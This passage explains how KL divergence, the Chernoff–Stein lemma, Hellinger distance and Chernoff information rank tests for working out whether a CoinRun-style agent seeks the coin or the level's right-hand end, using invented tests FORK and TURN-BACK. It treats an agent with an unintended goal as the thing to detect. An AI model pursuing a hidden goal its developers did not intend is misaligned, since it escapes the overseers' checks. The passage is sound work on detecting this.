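The steps of an episode usually depend on each other, but the chain rule still expresses the KL divergence of the whole episode as a sum. It equals the KL divergence of the first action plus the average KL divergence of each later action given the history before it. The average weights each history by its probability under the true goal.

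Suppose an agent on FORK's upper path runs through the coin and shows nothing more about its goal, while an agent on the lower path ends up in TURN-BACK. A coin-seeker takes the lower path 30% of the time, so KL(p‖q) for the episode is 0.339 + 0.3 × 2.26 = 1.02. An agent seeking the right-hand end takes it 70% of the time, so KL(q‖p) is 0.339 + 0.7 × 0.223 = 0.50. Chance events in the level, such as where a monster appears, add nothing because they have the same probability under both goals.

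### The Chernoff–Stein lemma

KL divergence also determines how fast one kind of mistake becomes rare. A tester can miss the coin goal, by naming the right end when the agent wants the coin, or wrongly announce the coin goal when the agent wants the right end. Suppose the tester caps the chance of a miss at 5% and, within that cap, uses the rule least likely to announce the coin goal wrongly. By the Chernoff–Stein lemma, the probability of a wrong announcement then falls roughly as exp(−n KL(p‖q)) over n independent trials, and a cap of 0.1% would give the same rate.

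The result is due to Charles Stein, who did not publish it. Herman Chernoff later wrote it up in *Large-Sample Theory* (1956), according to Kamatsuka's *On Hypothesis Testing via a Tunable Loss* (2022).

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hypothesis testing asymptotics I* (2016) proves the lemma with the law of large numbers, which is that an average over many independent trials tends toward its expected value.

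1. If the coin goal is true, the total log-likelihood ratio after n trials is close to n KL(p‖q). The tester announces the coin goal whenever the total exceeds a threshold T slightly below that. With enough trials, the chance of a miss drops below any cap.
2. A total above T means that the right-end goal gives the observed record of actions less than e^(−T) times the probability the coin goal gives it. The coin goal's probabilities for all such records add up to at most 1, so the right-end goal's add up to at most e^(−T). This limits the chance of a wrong announcement.
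3. No rule can have a faster rate. A rule that seldom misses must announce the coin goal for most of the records that a coin-seeker typically produces, and the right-end goal gives each of these about exp(−n KL(p‖q)) times the coin goal's probability.

In 100 trials of FORK, a coin-seeker's expected total is 33.9. If the tester sets T at 20, the agent has to take the upper path at least 62 times to reach it. A coin-seeker falls short 3.4% of the time. Step 2 limits the probability of a wrong announcement to e^(−20), or about 2 in a billion, and the exact probability is about 4 in 100 billion.

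Blahut also shows that if a tester insists on a faster rate, the chance of the other mistake approaches 1. In FORK, under the lemma, wrong announcements can fall no faster than exp(−0.339n). If the tester required them to fall as exp(−0.5n), Blahut's bound implies that the tester would miss more than 90% of coin-seekers after 1,000 trials.

The lemma extends beyond yes-or-no verdicts. Kamatsuka considers a tester who splits probability between the two hypotheses and is penalized more when the true one receives less. For a family of such penalties, the best rate is still the KL divergence. In *A doubly composite Chernoff–Stein lemma and its applications*, Lami (2025) studies hypotheses that each allow a set of distributions, as a goal hypothesis does when the tester doesn't know exactly how often the agent notices the coin.

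### False accusations and misses

Swapping the roles of the two goals reverses the direction of the divergence. If the tester caps the chance of wrongly announcing the coin goal, the chance of missing it falls roughly as exp(−n KL(q‖p)). In either case, the chance of the uncapped error falls at a rate set by the KL divergence whose first argument is the prediction of the wrongly announced goal.

Suppose we suspect an agent of having the coin goal. A tester who mainly worries about a false accusation should rank tests by KL(p‖q) and choose TURN-BACK, because an agent that wants the right end will almost never show the incriminating behavior. A tester who mainly worries about missing a coin-seeker should rank them by KL(q‖p) and choose FORK. Clearing an agent requires ordinary behavior that would be unlikely from a coin-seeker, and a coin-seeker behaves like an innocent agent in four out of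 five TURN-BACK trials.

In CoinRun itself the suspicion is reversed, because the developers wanted the agent to get the coin and the worry is that it wants the right end. The probability of wrongly concluding this when p is the true distribution falls at the rate KL(q‖p), which favors FORK. TURN-BACK is good for confirming that an agent wants the coin, but takes many trials to establish that the agent doesn't.

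The usual textbook setup suits a tester who fears misses. MIT OpenCourseWare caps the false alarm rate and minimizes the miss rate, because a miss is usually much worse. The score is then the KL divergence from the innocent prediction to the suspect one, which in this example is KL(q‖p). The direction is easy to get backwards, partly because writers number the errors differently. In TU Berlin's *Applications to Error Probability Analysis*, a Type I error means rejecting the default hypothesis when it is true. With Type I errors capped, Type II errors fall at the rate KL(P₀‖P₁), where P₀ is the default hypothesis's prediction. In Blahut's paper, a type 1 error means accepting the first hypothesis when the second is true. It is safer to write down which goal is true when the capped error occurs and put that goal's prediction first.

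### How many trials before the rates apply

The lemma describes what happens as the number of trials grows without limit. For FORK and TURN-BACK, the exact error probabilities can be calculated for smaller numbers of trials. Each column of the table caps the chance of one mistake at 5% and shows the lowest chance of the other that a fixed rule can achieve.

| Trials | Wrong announcement of the coin goal, FORK | Wrong announcement, TURN-BACK | Miss, FORK | Miss, TURN-BACK |
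|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.093 | 0.000014 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶⁸ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

TURN-BACK produces far fewer wrong announcements than FORK at every test length. FORK is supposed to miss less often, but after 14 trials its miss rate is twice TURN-BACK's. FORK's miss rate is slightly lower than TURN-BACK's at 50 trials and about a fifth of it at 100. For a tester limited to 14 trials, TURN-BACK is the better choice even if misses are the main worry.

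The lemma can also greatly underestimate the probability of a wrong announcement. For 50 trials of TURN-BACK, its estimate is about 10⁻⁴⁹, while the true value is about 10⁻²⁹. A coin-seeker turns back ten times on average in 50 trials, but to keep misses below 5% the tester has to accept as few as six turns back as evidence of a coin-seeker, and each turn back below ten reduces the evidence by more than 12 units.

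*Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing* (Lungu and Kontoyiannis, 2024) reports the same problem for a less extreme pair of predictions, in which an action has probability 0.6 under one hypothesis and 0.25 under the other. For 50 trials, the lemma's estimate is one in a million, regardless of the cap on the other mistake. The true probability is 0.1% when that cap is 1.6%, and 9.8% when it is 0.006%.

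Volker Strassen's refinement of the lemma explains much of the gap. When the cap is below one half, it adds a term that grows with √n and with the standard deviation of the log-likelihood ratio in a single trial, computed under the goal whose error rate the tester has capped. This standard deviation is 0.78 in FORK under either goal. In TURN-BACK it is 4.97 if the agent wants the coin and only 0.012 if it wants the right end. The evidence that clears an innocent agent in TURN-BACK therefore builds up with almost no random variation, so the test's miss rate keeps pace with FORK's for a long time despite the lower KL(q‖p).

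Strassen's formula works only for moderate caps. At the 0.006% cap, Lungu and Kontoyiannis find that it gives a probability of 84, which is impossible because probabilities cannot exceed 1. The estimates that came closest treat the cap as shrinking exponentially along with the other error. KL divergence has a more exact meaning when the tester can stop as soon as there is enough evidence, because it then determines the average speed of testing.

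### When the score is infinite

Suppose the tester believes that an agent heading for the right-hand end never turns back, and gives turning back probability 0 under that goal. A single turn back then has an infinite log-likelihood ratio and rules out the right-end goal. *Information Theory and Statistics* (Csiszár and Shields, 2004) gives the standard convention: an action contributes +∞ to KL(p‖q) if p allows it and q doesn't, and 0 if p gives it probability 0. One action of the first kind makes KL(p‖q) infinite, however rarely a coin-seeker takes it.

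The infinite score is correct for wrong announcements. If the tester announces the coin goal only after seeing the decisive action, the probability of a wrong announcement is zero, which is below any exponential curve. But the score doesn't reflect how long the tester has to wait for that action.

Compare three tests in which only a coin-seeker can take the decisive action, with probability 0.001, 0.2 or 0.9 per trial.

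| Probability of the decisive action | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) | Trials for a 99% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | ∞ | 0.001 | 4,603 |
| 0.2 | ∞ | 0.223 | 21 |
| 0.9 | ∞ | 2.30 | 2 |

KL(p‖q) ranks the three tests equally, and all of them above FORK. Yet 31 trials of FORK are enough to bring both kinds of mistake below 1%, while the test with the rarest decisive action needs thousands.

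KL(q‖p) breaks the tie. If a coin-seeker takes the decisive action with probability r, it avoids that action for n trials with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which equals exp(−n KL(q‖p)). Total variation also breaks the tie, since it equals r in these tests. If p and q have no action in common, both directions are infinite, but one trial is then enough to tell the hypotheses apart, so a tie between two such tests does no harm.

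Replacing the zero with a small number, as TURN-BACK does with 0.000001, makes the score finite, but the score then depends on which small number the tester picks. Csiszár and Shields note that KL divergence is continuous wherever every action has a positive probability under q, which excludes these cases.

### Adding the two directions

A common way to avoid choosing a direction is to add the two divergences. Cook, in *Turning K-L divergence into a metric*, defines this sum, KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p), as the Jeffreys divergence. It is symmetric, so the order of the goals doesn't matter. It is 0.678 for FORK and 2.49 for TURN-BACK.

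Cook points out that the sum of the two directions still isn't a true distance, because a detour through a third point can be shorter than the direct route. If an action has probability 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 under three hypotheses, the sum is 0.17 between the first and second and 0.27 between the second and third, but 0.88 between the first and third. This doesn't matter for ranking tests of two goals, which never involves a third hypothesis.

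The more serious problem is that the sum isn't the rate of either mistake. For TURN-BACK, 91% of the sum comes from KL(p‖q). A tester who mainly wants to avoid misses and ranks by the sum would put TURN-BACK well ahead of FORK, even though FORK has the better rate for misses. Averaging the two directions instead doesn't change the ranking, because it halves every test's score.

The sum is the right rate for a different task, in which a tester has two agents, one that wants the coin and one that wants the right-hand end, and must say which is which. In each round, the tester runs one trial with each agent. The evidence from a round is the log-likelihood ratio of one agent's action minus that of the other's, and on average it favors the correct answer by KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p), whichever agent is which. By the Chernoff–Stein lemma, this sum is the rate per round for either mistake. TURN-BACK is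 the better test here because the agent that wants the coin will eventually turn back.

Summing the two directions doesn't break ties at infinity, because adding a finite number to an infinite one leaves it infinite. The tests with decisive actions of probability 0.2 and 0.9 both have infinite Jeffreys divergence, even though their finite divergences, 0.223 and 2.30, differ.

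## Hellinger distance and the number of trials needed

The squared Hellinger distance gives different scores to the two tests that both score infinity under the Jeffreys divergence. It is 0.106 for the test whose decisive action has probability 0.2 and 0.684 for the one where it has probability 0.9. It also gives a fair estimate of how many trials a tester needs when the two goals are equally likely beforehand, but that estimate can be several times too high when one goal is much less likely than the other.

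### The Bhattacharyya coefficient

The Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC) measures how much the two predictions overlap:

BC = Σ √(p(a) q(a))

It is 1 when the predictions are equal and 0 when they share no action. The squared Hellinger distance is what is left:

H² = 1 − BC = ½ Σ (√p(a) − √q(a))²

In FORK, each path contributes √0.21 = 0.458 to BC, so BC is 0.9165 and H² is 0.0835. In TURN-BACK, staying contributes 0.8944 and turning back only √(0.2 × 0.000001) = 0.0004, so BC is 0.8949 and H² is 0.1051. If the probability of 0.000001 were exactly zero, H² would rise only to 0.1056, but KL(p‖q) would be infinite.

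Writers scale the distance differently. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) omits the factor of ½, which doubles every score without changing the ranking. Another version, the Bhattacharyya distance −ln BC, also ranks any two tests as H² does. It is 0.087 for FORK and 0.111 for TURN-BACK. According to the entry *Bhattacharyya distance* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Bhattacharyya defined a different distance, and this one has the name only because it uses the Bhattacharyya coefficient.

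BC multiplies over independent trials. The probability of a sequence of actions is the product of the individual probabilities, and the same holds for their square roots, so the sum over all sequences splits into one factor per trial. Two trials of FORK have a BC of 0.9165² = 0.84, and n trials have a BC of 0.9165ⁿ. The same rule applies across different tests, so ten trials of each test give 0.418 × 0.329 = 0.138. Total variation doesn't multiply this way, so researchers who calculate how many trials they need usually work with Hellinger distance instead.

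### From overlap to error

With equal priors, BC puts the Bayes error between two limits, which *A New Family of Bounded Divergence Measures and Application to Signal Detection* (2012) credits to the engineer Thomas Kailath:

½(1 − √(1 − BC²)) ≤ Bayes error ≤ ½ BC

The upper limit holds because the smaller of two numbers is at most the square root of their product. The lower limit follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that total variation is at most √(1 − BC²). For n trials, BCⁿ replaces BC.

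| Test | Trials | Lower limit | Bayes error | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORK | 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.458 |
| TURN-BACK | 1 | 0.277 | 0.400 | 0.447 |
| FORK | 10 | 0.046 | 0.099 | 0.209 |
| TURN-BACK | 10 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.165 |

FORK's error after one trial equals the lower limit, as it does for any two-action test where switching goals swaps the two actions' probabilities. The upper limit is exact for a test in which each goal has its own decisive action and every other action has the same probability under both goals. After one trial, both limits are lower for TURN-BACK, although FORK has the lower error. After ten trials, TURN-BACK has the lower error.

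*General Classes of Lower Bounds on the Probability of Error* (Routtenberg and Tabrikian, 2010) reviews limits of this kind and notes that the lower limit from BC is always tighter than the one from the Jeffreys divergence, J. This is because BC² is never less than exp(−J/2). In TURN-BACK, BC² is 0.80 and exp(−J/2) is 0.29, because the rare, nearly conclusive action increases J much more than it reduces the overlap.

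### Trials needed when the goals are equally likely

To be sure of an error of at most δ, a tester can run trials until ½BCⁿ falls to δ, which takes ln(1/2δ)/(−ln BC) of them. The lower limit shows that no method of judging the results can cut this number by much more than half when δ is small. Since −ln BC is close to H² for small H², this gives a simple law:

trials needed ≈ ln(1/δ) / H², up to a constant factor

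Pensia and colleagues trace the first explicit statement of the law to Bar-Yossef's 2002 work, though they suspect it was known earlier. They state it for H² and δ of at most 1/8, and both invented tests meet these conditions.

| Test | H² | ln(1/δ)/H² for δ = 1% | Range from the two limits | Trials actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORK | 0.0835 | 55 | 19–45 | 31 |
| TURN-BACK | 0.1051 | 44 | 15–36 | 18 |

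The law ranks the tests correctly but understates the difference. TURN-BACK needs 42% fewer trials than FORK, whereas the law predicts 21% fewer. "Up to a constant factor" means that the true number of trials lies between two fixed multiples of the formula's value, and two tests can fall at different points in that range. The ranking is fairly safe when one test's H² is ten times another's, but when they differ by a quarter, as here, the tester should calculate the errors.

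The cap on H² excludes tests that separate the two goals too well for the formula to hold. If the goals never lead to the same action, one trial is enough to tell them apart for any δ, but the number of trials the formula gives keeps growing as δ shrinks. When H² is at most 0.125, a single trial always leaves an error above 1/4.

The cap on δ matters for a tester who would accept a verdict only slightly better than a guess. Suppose one test is a fork where the agent goes up with probability 0.55 under one goal and 0.45 under the other, and a second test has an action that occurs with probability 0.01 under one goal and never under the other. Both tests have a BC of √0.99, so their Hellinger distances are equal. An error of 0.45 takes one trial of the fork and 11 of the rare-action test. An error of 1% takes about 540 trials of the fork and 390 of the rare-action test, so the ranking reverses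 and the ratio between the two is much smaller. Pensia and colleagues show that for an error of (1 − γ)/2, with γ small, the number of trials can lie anywhere from about γ²/H² to about γ/H². The fork is at the low end and the rare-action test at the high end.

### When one goal starts out unlikely

Let α be the prior of the less likely goal, which is also the tester's error without any trials.

Suppose α is 0.001 and the tester wants an average error of 0.0001. Misses add little to the average because few agents have the unlikely goal, so the tester can miss almost 10% of those agents. But false accusations have to be rarer than about 1 in 10,000. H² stays the same when the two goals are swapped, so it can't show whether a test is good at preventing false accusations in particular.

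The 2024 theorem of Pensia and colleagues gives the number of trials, again up to a constant factor, for every target of at most α/4 and for H² up to 0.125. The symbol I is the mutual information between the goal and one action, which is the prior-weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence.

| Target error δ | Trials needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| from α/100 to α/4 | α ln(1/α) / I |
| from α² to α/100 | ln(α/δ) × the trials for a prior α′ and a target α′/4 |
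| below α² | ln(1/δ) / H² |

In the top row, the tester starts with uncertainty of roughly α ln(1/α) and each trial removes about I of it, so the number of trials is roughly the first divided by the second. Fano's inequality, a standard limit on how accurately anyone can guess from partial information, shows that the tester needs at least this many trials, up to a constant. The hard part of the paper was proving that this many are enough. Mutual information works here because it takes the prior into account.

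In the bottom row, Hellinger distance is enough again. If δ is α², the tester can miss up to a fraction α of the agents with the unlikely goal and falsely accuse up to a fraction of about α² of the others. The number of trials depends on the logarithms of these two limits, which differ only by a factor of about 2. As δ shrinks further, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 1.

The middle row exists only for priors below 1%. Its method splits the trials into T groups, reaches a verdict in each group and takes the median verdict. T is ln(α/δ)/ln 8, rounded down. The problem within each group is easier, with prior α′ = α^(1/T). For a prior of one in a million and a target of one in ten billion, T is 4 and α′ is about 0.03. The test therefore needs about nine times as many trials as one that starts with a 3% prior and aims to reduce the error to a quarter of that. Fano's inequality gives too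 low a figure in this range, so Pensia and colleagues needed a separate argument to show that the median is close to the best possible method.

Kazemi, Pensia and Jog (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints*, replaced the three rows with a single formula for targets up to α/16. It changes the exponents in BC from ½ and ½ to λ and 1 − λ:

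B = Σ p(a)^λ q(a)^(1−λ), with λ = ln((1−α)/δ) / [ln(α/δ) + ln((1−α)/δ)]

Here p is the distribution of outcomes under the less likely goal. The number of trials needed is between half and twice λ ln(α/δ)/ln(1/B). With equal priors, λ is ½ and B is BC. As α shrinks with δ/α fixed, λ rises towards 1, and as δ shrinks with α fixed, λ returns to ½.

For a coin goal with a prior of 0.05 and a target of 0.0025, λ is 0.66. The formula gives 13 to 52 trials for FORK and 7 to 28 for TURN-BACK. Direct calculation gives 36 for FORK and 14 for TURN-BACK. Because the formula's ranges overlap, we can't prove that TURN-BACK is better even with this sharper formula.

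### An action that only one goal allows

Pensia and colleagues illustrate the effect of a low prior with the simplest lopsided test, in which an action has probability 0 under one goal and ε under the other. The tester wants to reduce the error from α to α/10.

If only the unlikely goal allows the action, seeing the action once proves that the agent has that goal. The only possible mistake is to miss an agent that has the goal but hasn't yet taken the action, which happens with probability α(1 − ε)ⁿ. The tester needs (1 − ε)ⁿ to fall to 1/10, which takes about 2.3/ε trials whatever α is.

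If only the likely goal allows the action, seeing the action rules out the unlikely goal. Each trial without the action is evidence for the unlikely goal, but the tester needs enough of these trials to outweigh the prior. The error after n trials is the smaller of α and (1 − α)(1 − ε)ⁿ, so reducing it to α/10 takes about ln(10/α)/ε trials.

With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the first case needs 230 trials and the second needs 917. In the second case, the first 687 trials don't reduce the error, because the likely goal is still more probable even if the action never occurs in them. If α is one in a million, the first case still needs 230 trials, but the second needs 1,604. H² is 0.005 throughout. At α = 0.001, the equal-prior law would give 1,837 trials, about eight times the number needed in the first case and twice the number needed in the second.

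The same happens in TURN-BACK when a worrying goal starts with a prior of 0.001 and the tester wants an error of 0.0001.

| Test | Worrying goal | ln(1/δ)/H² | α ln(1/α)/I | Trials actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TURN-BACK | coin | 88 | 5 | 11 |
| TURN-BACK | right end | 88 | 31 | 42 |
| FORK | either | 110 | 20 | 43 |

TURN-BACK needs about a quarter as many trials as FORK if the coin goal is the worrying one, and almost the same number if the right-end goal is. Mutual information reflects the large difference in the first case but wrongly ranks FORK above TURN-BACK in the second. Hellinger distance scores TURN-BACK slightly higher than FORK, by the same margin whichever goal is worrying.

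So a tester with a low prior on a worrying goal should look for an action that only an agent with that goal would take. If the harmless goal never produces the action, the number of trials needed barely depends on the prior. But "never" has to be exact. Turning back has a probability of one in a million under the right-end goal, and if the coin goal's prior is also one in a million, a single turn back raises the coin goal's probability to only 1/6.

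These small numbers of trials also depend on the assumption that missing an agent with the worrying goal is no worse than a false accusation. The target of 0.0001 lets the tester miss 8.6% of coin-seekers in TURN-BACK. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false accusation, this exactly cancels the prior of 0.001, and the equal-prior law applies again. A tester who would rather cap the two mistakes separately can convert the caps into a prior and a target. For example, caps of 0.1% on false accusations and 10% on misses correspond to a prior of about 1% on the worrying goal and a target of about 0.1%. Pensia and colleagues prove that the conversion is accurate up to a constant factor when both caps are at most 1/8.

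### Earlier comparisons: signals and wavebands

Radio and radar engineers argued about these scores long before anyone tested the goals of AI agents. They had to choose signals that a receiver could tell apart in noise. The error probability was often too hard to minimize directly, so they used the Jeffreys divergence, which they called "the divergence", as a substitute. Kailath (1967), in *The Divergence and Bhattacharyya Distance Measures in Signal Selection*, compared it with the Bhattacharyya distance, −ln BC. The Bhattacharyya distance was often easier to calculate, and in the problems Kailath worked through, it gave results at least as good as the divergence and often better. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes the Bhattacharyya distance as superior in general, but Kailath's claim covers only those problems.

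Researchers at Purdue University faced the question in remote sensing. Airborne scanners measured the light reflected from farmland in many wavebands, and a program used the measurements to classify what was growing there. Using every band was slow, so the researchers wanted the few bands that best separated all the classes. They scored each set of bands by the average divergence over all pairs of classes.

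According to Swain in *Data Processing I*, the problem was that divergence keeps growing as two classes move apart, while classification accuracy can't exceed 100%. A few pairs that were already easy to separate could therefore dominate the average. At first, the program let users set a ceiling on the divergence, but they had to learn what ceiling suited each kind of problem. The Purdue group found that a distance based on BC, which has a built-in ceiling, selected bands much more reliably. The group then converted the divergence D into a similar measure, 2(1 − exp(−D/8)), which needed less computation, and adopted it as its standard.

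Swain and King (1973), in *Two Effective Feature Selection Criteria for Multispectral Remote Sensing*, set out to explain the improvement. They generated 2,790 artificial data sets with statistics typical of real scanner data, each with 1,000 observations from each of two classes and one to six measurements per observation. For each set, they calculated the divergence, the transformed divergence and the Jeffreys–Matusita distance, which is 2(1 − BC), and compared these scores with the share of observations classified correctly. Between 75% and 100% accuracy, divergence rose much faster than accuracy. The other two scores followed accuracy more closely, and the Jeffreys–Matusita distance predicted it most precisely.

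The data were all normally distributed and modeled on one application, and Swain and King suggested that others repeat the experiment with random statistics. The choice of measure also made little difference when the Purdue group classified whole fields instead of single points. Dean and Hoffer (1983), in *Feature Selection Methodologies Using Simulated Thematic Mapper Data*, later found that principal component analysis, which looks for the directions in which the data vary most, was better than the transformed divergence at indicating the best wavebands.

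Swain and King also state that if one set of bands scores higher than another on any of these measures, it has the lower error for some choice of priors. TURN-BACK has the higher H², and its one-trial error is lower when the prior of the coin goal is low.

A tester with three goals faces the Purdue problem, which doesn't arise with two goals because there is no average to distort. Suppose the agent may want the coin, the right-hand end or the tall wall at that end. One candidate test moves the coin off the agent's path. An agent that wants the coin goes to it with probability 0.999, and an agent with either of the other goals does so with probability 0.001. The other test has three exits, and each kind of agent takes its own exit with probability 0.95 and each of the other two with probability 0.025.

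| Test | Average Jeffreys divergence over the three pairs | Average H² over the three pairs | Error after one trial, equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved coin | 9.19 | 0.625 | 0.334 |
| Three exits | 6.73 | 0.667 | 0.050 |

The moved coin separates the coin goal almost perfectly from the other two but can't separate those two from each other. It still scores higher on the Jeffreys divergence, because two huge scores outweigh a zero. Average H² is higher for the three exits, which are the better test here, but a bounded score doesn't always prevent the mistake. If each agent took its own exit only 80% of the time, the three exits would still have the lower error, 0.2, but their average H² would fall to 0.334, well below that of the moved coin.

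## Chernoff information and the rate at which errors shrink

The upper bound ½BCⁿ on the Bayes error after n trials uses the exponent ½ for both predictions. Any two positive exponents that add up to 1 also give a valid bound, and for TURN-BACK an uneven pair gives a much lower one. The Chernoff information is the score from the pair that gives the lowest bound. If the tester fixes the number of trials in advance and wants both kinds of error to become rare, the Chernoff information is also the exact rate at which the Bayes error shrinks. It is 0.087 for FORK and 0.158 for TURN-BACK.

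### Definition

For a number s between 0 and 1, let

c(s) = −ln Σ p(a)^s q(a)^(1−s)

The Chernoff information C is the largest value of c(s). Herman Chernoff proposed it in 1952. At s = ½ the sum is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, so c(½) is −ln BC.

*An Introductory Review on Some Information-Theoretic Measures for Discrimination Between Probability Distributions* (Hamada, 2021) describes the shape of c(s) when every action is possible under both goals. The curve is zero at s = 0 and s = 1 and forms an arch in between. Its slope is KL(q‖p) at s = 0 and −KL(p‖q) at s = 1. *Revisiting Chernoff Information with Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families* (Nielsen, 2022) proves that the best s is unique, since the arch has only one peak. Swapping the goals reflects the arch without changing its height, so the tester doesn't have to choose which goal to put first.

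| s | c(s) for FORK | c(s) for TURN-BACK |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.111 |
| 0.6 | 0.084 | 0.132 |
| 0.7 | 0.073 | 0.150 |
| 0.79 | 0.057 | 0.158 |
| 0.9 | 0.031 | 0.131 |

FORK's two KL divergences are equal, so its arch is symmetric and peaks at s = 0.5. TURN-BACK's arch rises with a slope of 0.223 at the left end and falls with a slope of 2.26 at the right end, so its peak is farther right, at s = 0.79.

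The arch also lies below its tangent lines at its two ends. Those lines cross at a height equal to the product of the two KL divergences divided by their sum, so C can't be higher than that. This upper bound is 0.169 for FORK and 0.203 for TURN-BACK. One very large KL divergence can't raise C much if the other is small.

### An upper limit on the error

With equal priors, the limit takes five steps.

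1. After n trials, the Bayes error is half the sum, over all possible records of n actions, of the smaller of the two probabilities that the goals give the record.
2. For any positive numbers a and b, min(a, b) ≤ a^s b^(1−s). If a is the smaller, then a = a^s a^(1−s), and replacing the second a with b can only increase the product. The same argument works if b is the smaller.
3. The error is therefore at most half the sum over all records of P^s Q^(1−s), where P and Q are the record's probabilities under the two goals.
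4. As with BC, the sum over records splits into one factor per trial, so it comes to exp(−n c(s)).
5. This holds for every s, so the tester can use the s that maximizes c(s).

The result is

Bayes error ≤ ½ exp(−nC)

Landsman (2026) stresses in *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* that this limit holds for any number of trials, not just a large one. For ten trials of TURN-BACK, the limit is 0.103, compared with 0.165 from the Bhattacharyya coefficient.

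If the coin goal has prior π instead of ½, the same steps give the error bound π^s (1 − π)^(1−s) exp(−nC). The prior changes the factor in front but not the exponent.

### Why no rule does better

An upper limit alone doesn't rule out a cleverer way of judging the records that makes the error shrink faster. To rule it out, take the best s and define an intermediate distribution r between the two predictions:

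r(a) = p(a)^s q(a)^(1−s) / Σ p^s q^(1−s)

Nielsen shows that KL(r‖p) and KL(r‖q) both equal C, so r is equally far from both goals. The two divergences are equal because the slope of c(s) is minus the average log-likelihood ratio under r, and that slope is zero at the peak. Actions drawn from r therefore favor neither goal on average.

This makes r easy to find when there are two actions. In FORK, r gives each path probability 0.5. In TURN-BACK, each turn back adds 12.21 and each stay subtracts 0.223, so they cancel on average if the agent turns back with probability 0.223/(12.21 + 0.223) = 0.018, about once in 56 trials. The KL divergence from this distribution to either prediction is 0.158.

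Now imagine a third agent, with neither goal, whose actions follow r.

1. The tester runs n trials with this agent and names one of the two goals. Whatever rule the tester uses, one of the names comes up at least half the time. Suppose it is the coin goal.
2. An agent that wants the right end can produce the same records by luck. By the law of large numbers, it gives a typical record of the third agent about exp(−n KL(r‖q)) = exp(−nC) times the probability that the third agent does.
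3. The rule therefore names the coin goal for a right-end agent with probability of at least about ½ exp(−nC).
4. If the more frequent name in step 1 is the right-end goal, the same argument with p in place of q shows that the rule misses coin-seekers at least that often.

So at least one of the two error probabilities shrinks no faster than exp(−nC), up to factors that don't affect the rate. Landsman gets the same result from Sanov's theorem, which gives the rate at which observed frequencies become unlikely to stray from the true probabilities. The most likely way for either agent to be mistaken for the other is to take actions with the frequencies in r. In TURN-BACK, a coin-seeker would have to turn back only 1.8% of the time instead of 20%.

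### Exact errors of FORK and TURN-BACK

For a small number of trials, the tester can calculate the errors directly and compare them with the upper limit.

| Trials | Error, FORK | Error, TURN-BACK | ½ exp(−nC), FORK | ½ exp(−nC), TURN-BACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.458 | 0.427 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.256 | 0.385 | 0.311 |
| 5 | 0.163 | 0.164 | 0.323 | 0.227 |
| 7 | 0.126 | 0.105 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
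| 9 | 0.099 | 0.067 | 0.228 | 0.121 |

The two tests have almost equal error after five trials, and TURN-BACK has the lower error from the sixth trial on. TURN-BACK's error is also slightly lower after four trials (0.205 against 0.216), because ties mean that FORK's error falls only on odd-numbered trials. The upper limit is lower for TURN-BACK even for a single trial, where FORK is clearly better.

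The ratio between the two errors then grows quickly. After 50 trials the error is 0.0017 for FORK and 0.00003 for TURN-BACK, and after 100 trials the errors are 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁹.

Chernoff proposed comparing the efficiency of two tests by the ratio of their scores, according to *Weighted Chernoff Information and Optimal Loss Exponent in Context-Sensitive Hypothesis Testing* (Kelbert and Kalimulina, 2026). The ratio here is 1.81, so in the long run FORK needs 1.81 times as many trials as TURN-BACK to reach the same error. The ratio is already a good guide at an error of 1%, which takes 31 trials of FORK and 18 of TURN-BACK.

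TURN-BACK's error doesn't shrink smoothly, though. At first nearly all of it comes from coin-seekers that never turn back, so it is multiplied by 0.8 with each trial, a rate of 0.223 instead of 0.158. After about 45 trials, the main risk is that a right-end agent has turned back once by accident, and more trials increase that risk. The error barely falls between the 50th and 55th trials, from 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.0 × 10⁻⁵. From the 56th trial on, one turn back no longer outweighs all the stays, so the tester requires two and the error starts falling again. The rate of 0.158 is an average over many such cycles.

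### How far Hellinger distance can be wrong

Hellinger distance ranks tests by −ln BC, which is c(½), the height of the arch in the middle. Chernoff information is the height at the peak. The arch shape limits the difference between them:

−ln BC ≤ C ≤ 2 × (−ln BC)

The first inequality holds because the peak is at least as high as the middle. For the second, if the peak is at s* ≥ ½, a straight line from the left end of the arch to the peak has a height of at least C/(2s*) at s = ½, because the left end has a height of zero or more. The arch lies on or above this line, so −ln BC is at least C/(2s*), which is at least C/2 because s* can't exceed 1. If s* is below ½, the same argument works from the right end.

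For TURN-BACK, C is 1.42 times −ln BC. The factor reaches 2 when one action is possible under only one goal and the other actions all carry the same small amount of evidence. This would be true of TURN-BACK if the right-end agent had zero probability of turning back. C would then be 0.223 and −ln BC would be 0.112.

Two tests can therefore rank in opposite orders on −ln BC and C only if their values of −ln BC are within a factor of two. In a sharper fork, for example, the agent goes up with probability 0.74 under the coin goal and 0.26 under the right-end goal. The fork's −ln BC is 0.131, so it scores higher than TURN-BACK on Hellinger distance. Its C is also 0.131, because for a symmetric test the maximum that defines C falls at the midpoint, and this is less than TURN-BACK's 0.158. The fork has the lower error after 11 trials, 0.041 against 0.043, but TURN-BACK's is lower from the 12th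 trial on.

Total variation gives a much weaker guarantee. *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures* shows that the smallest Chernoff information a test can have for a given total variation TV is −½ ln(1 − TV²).

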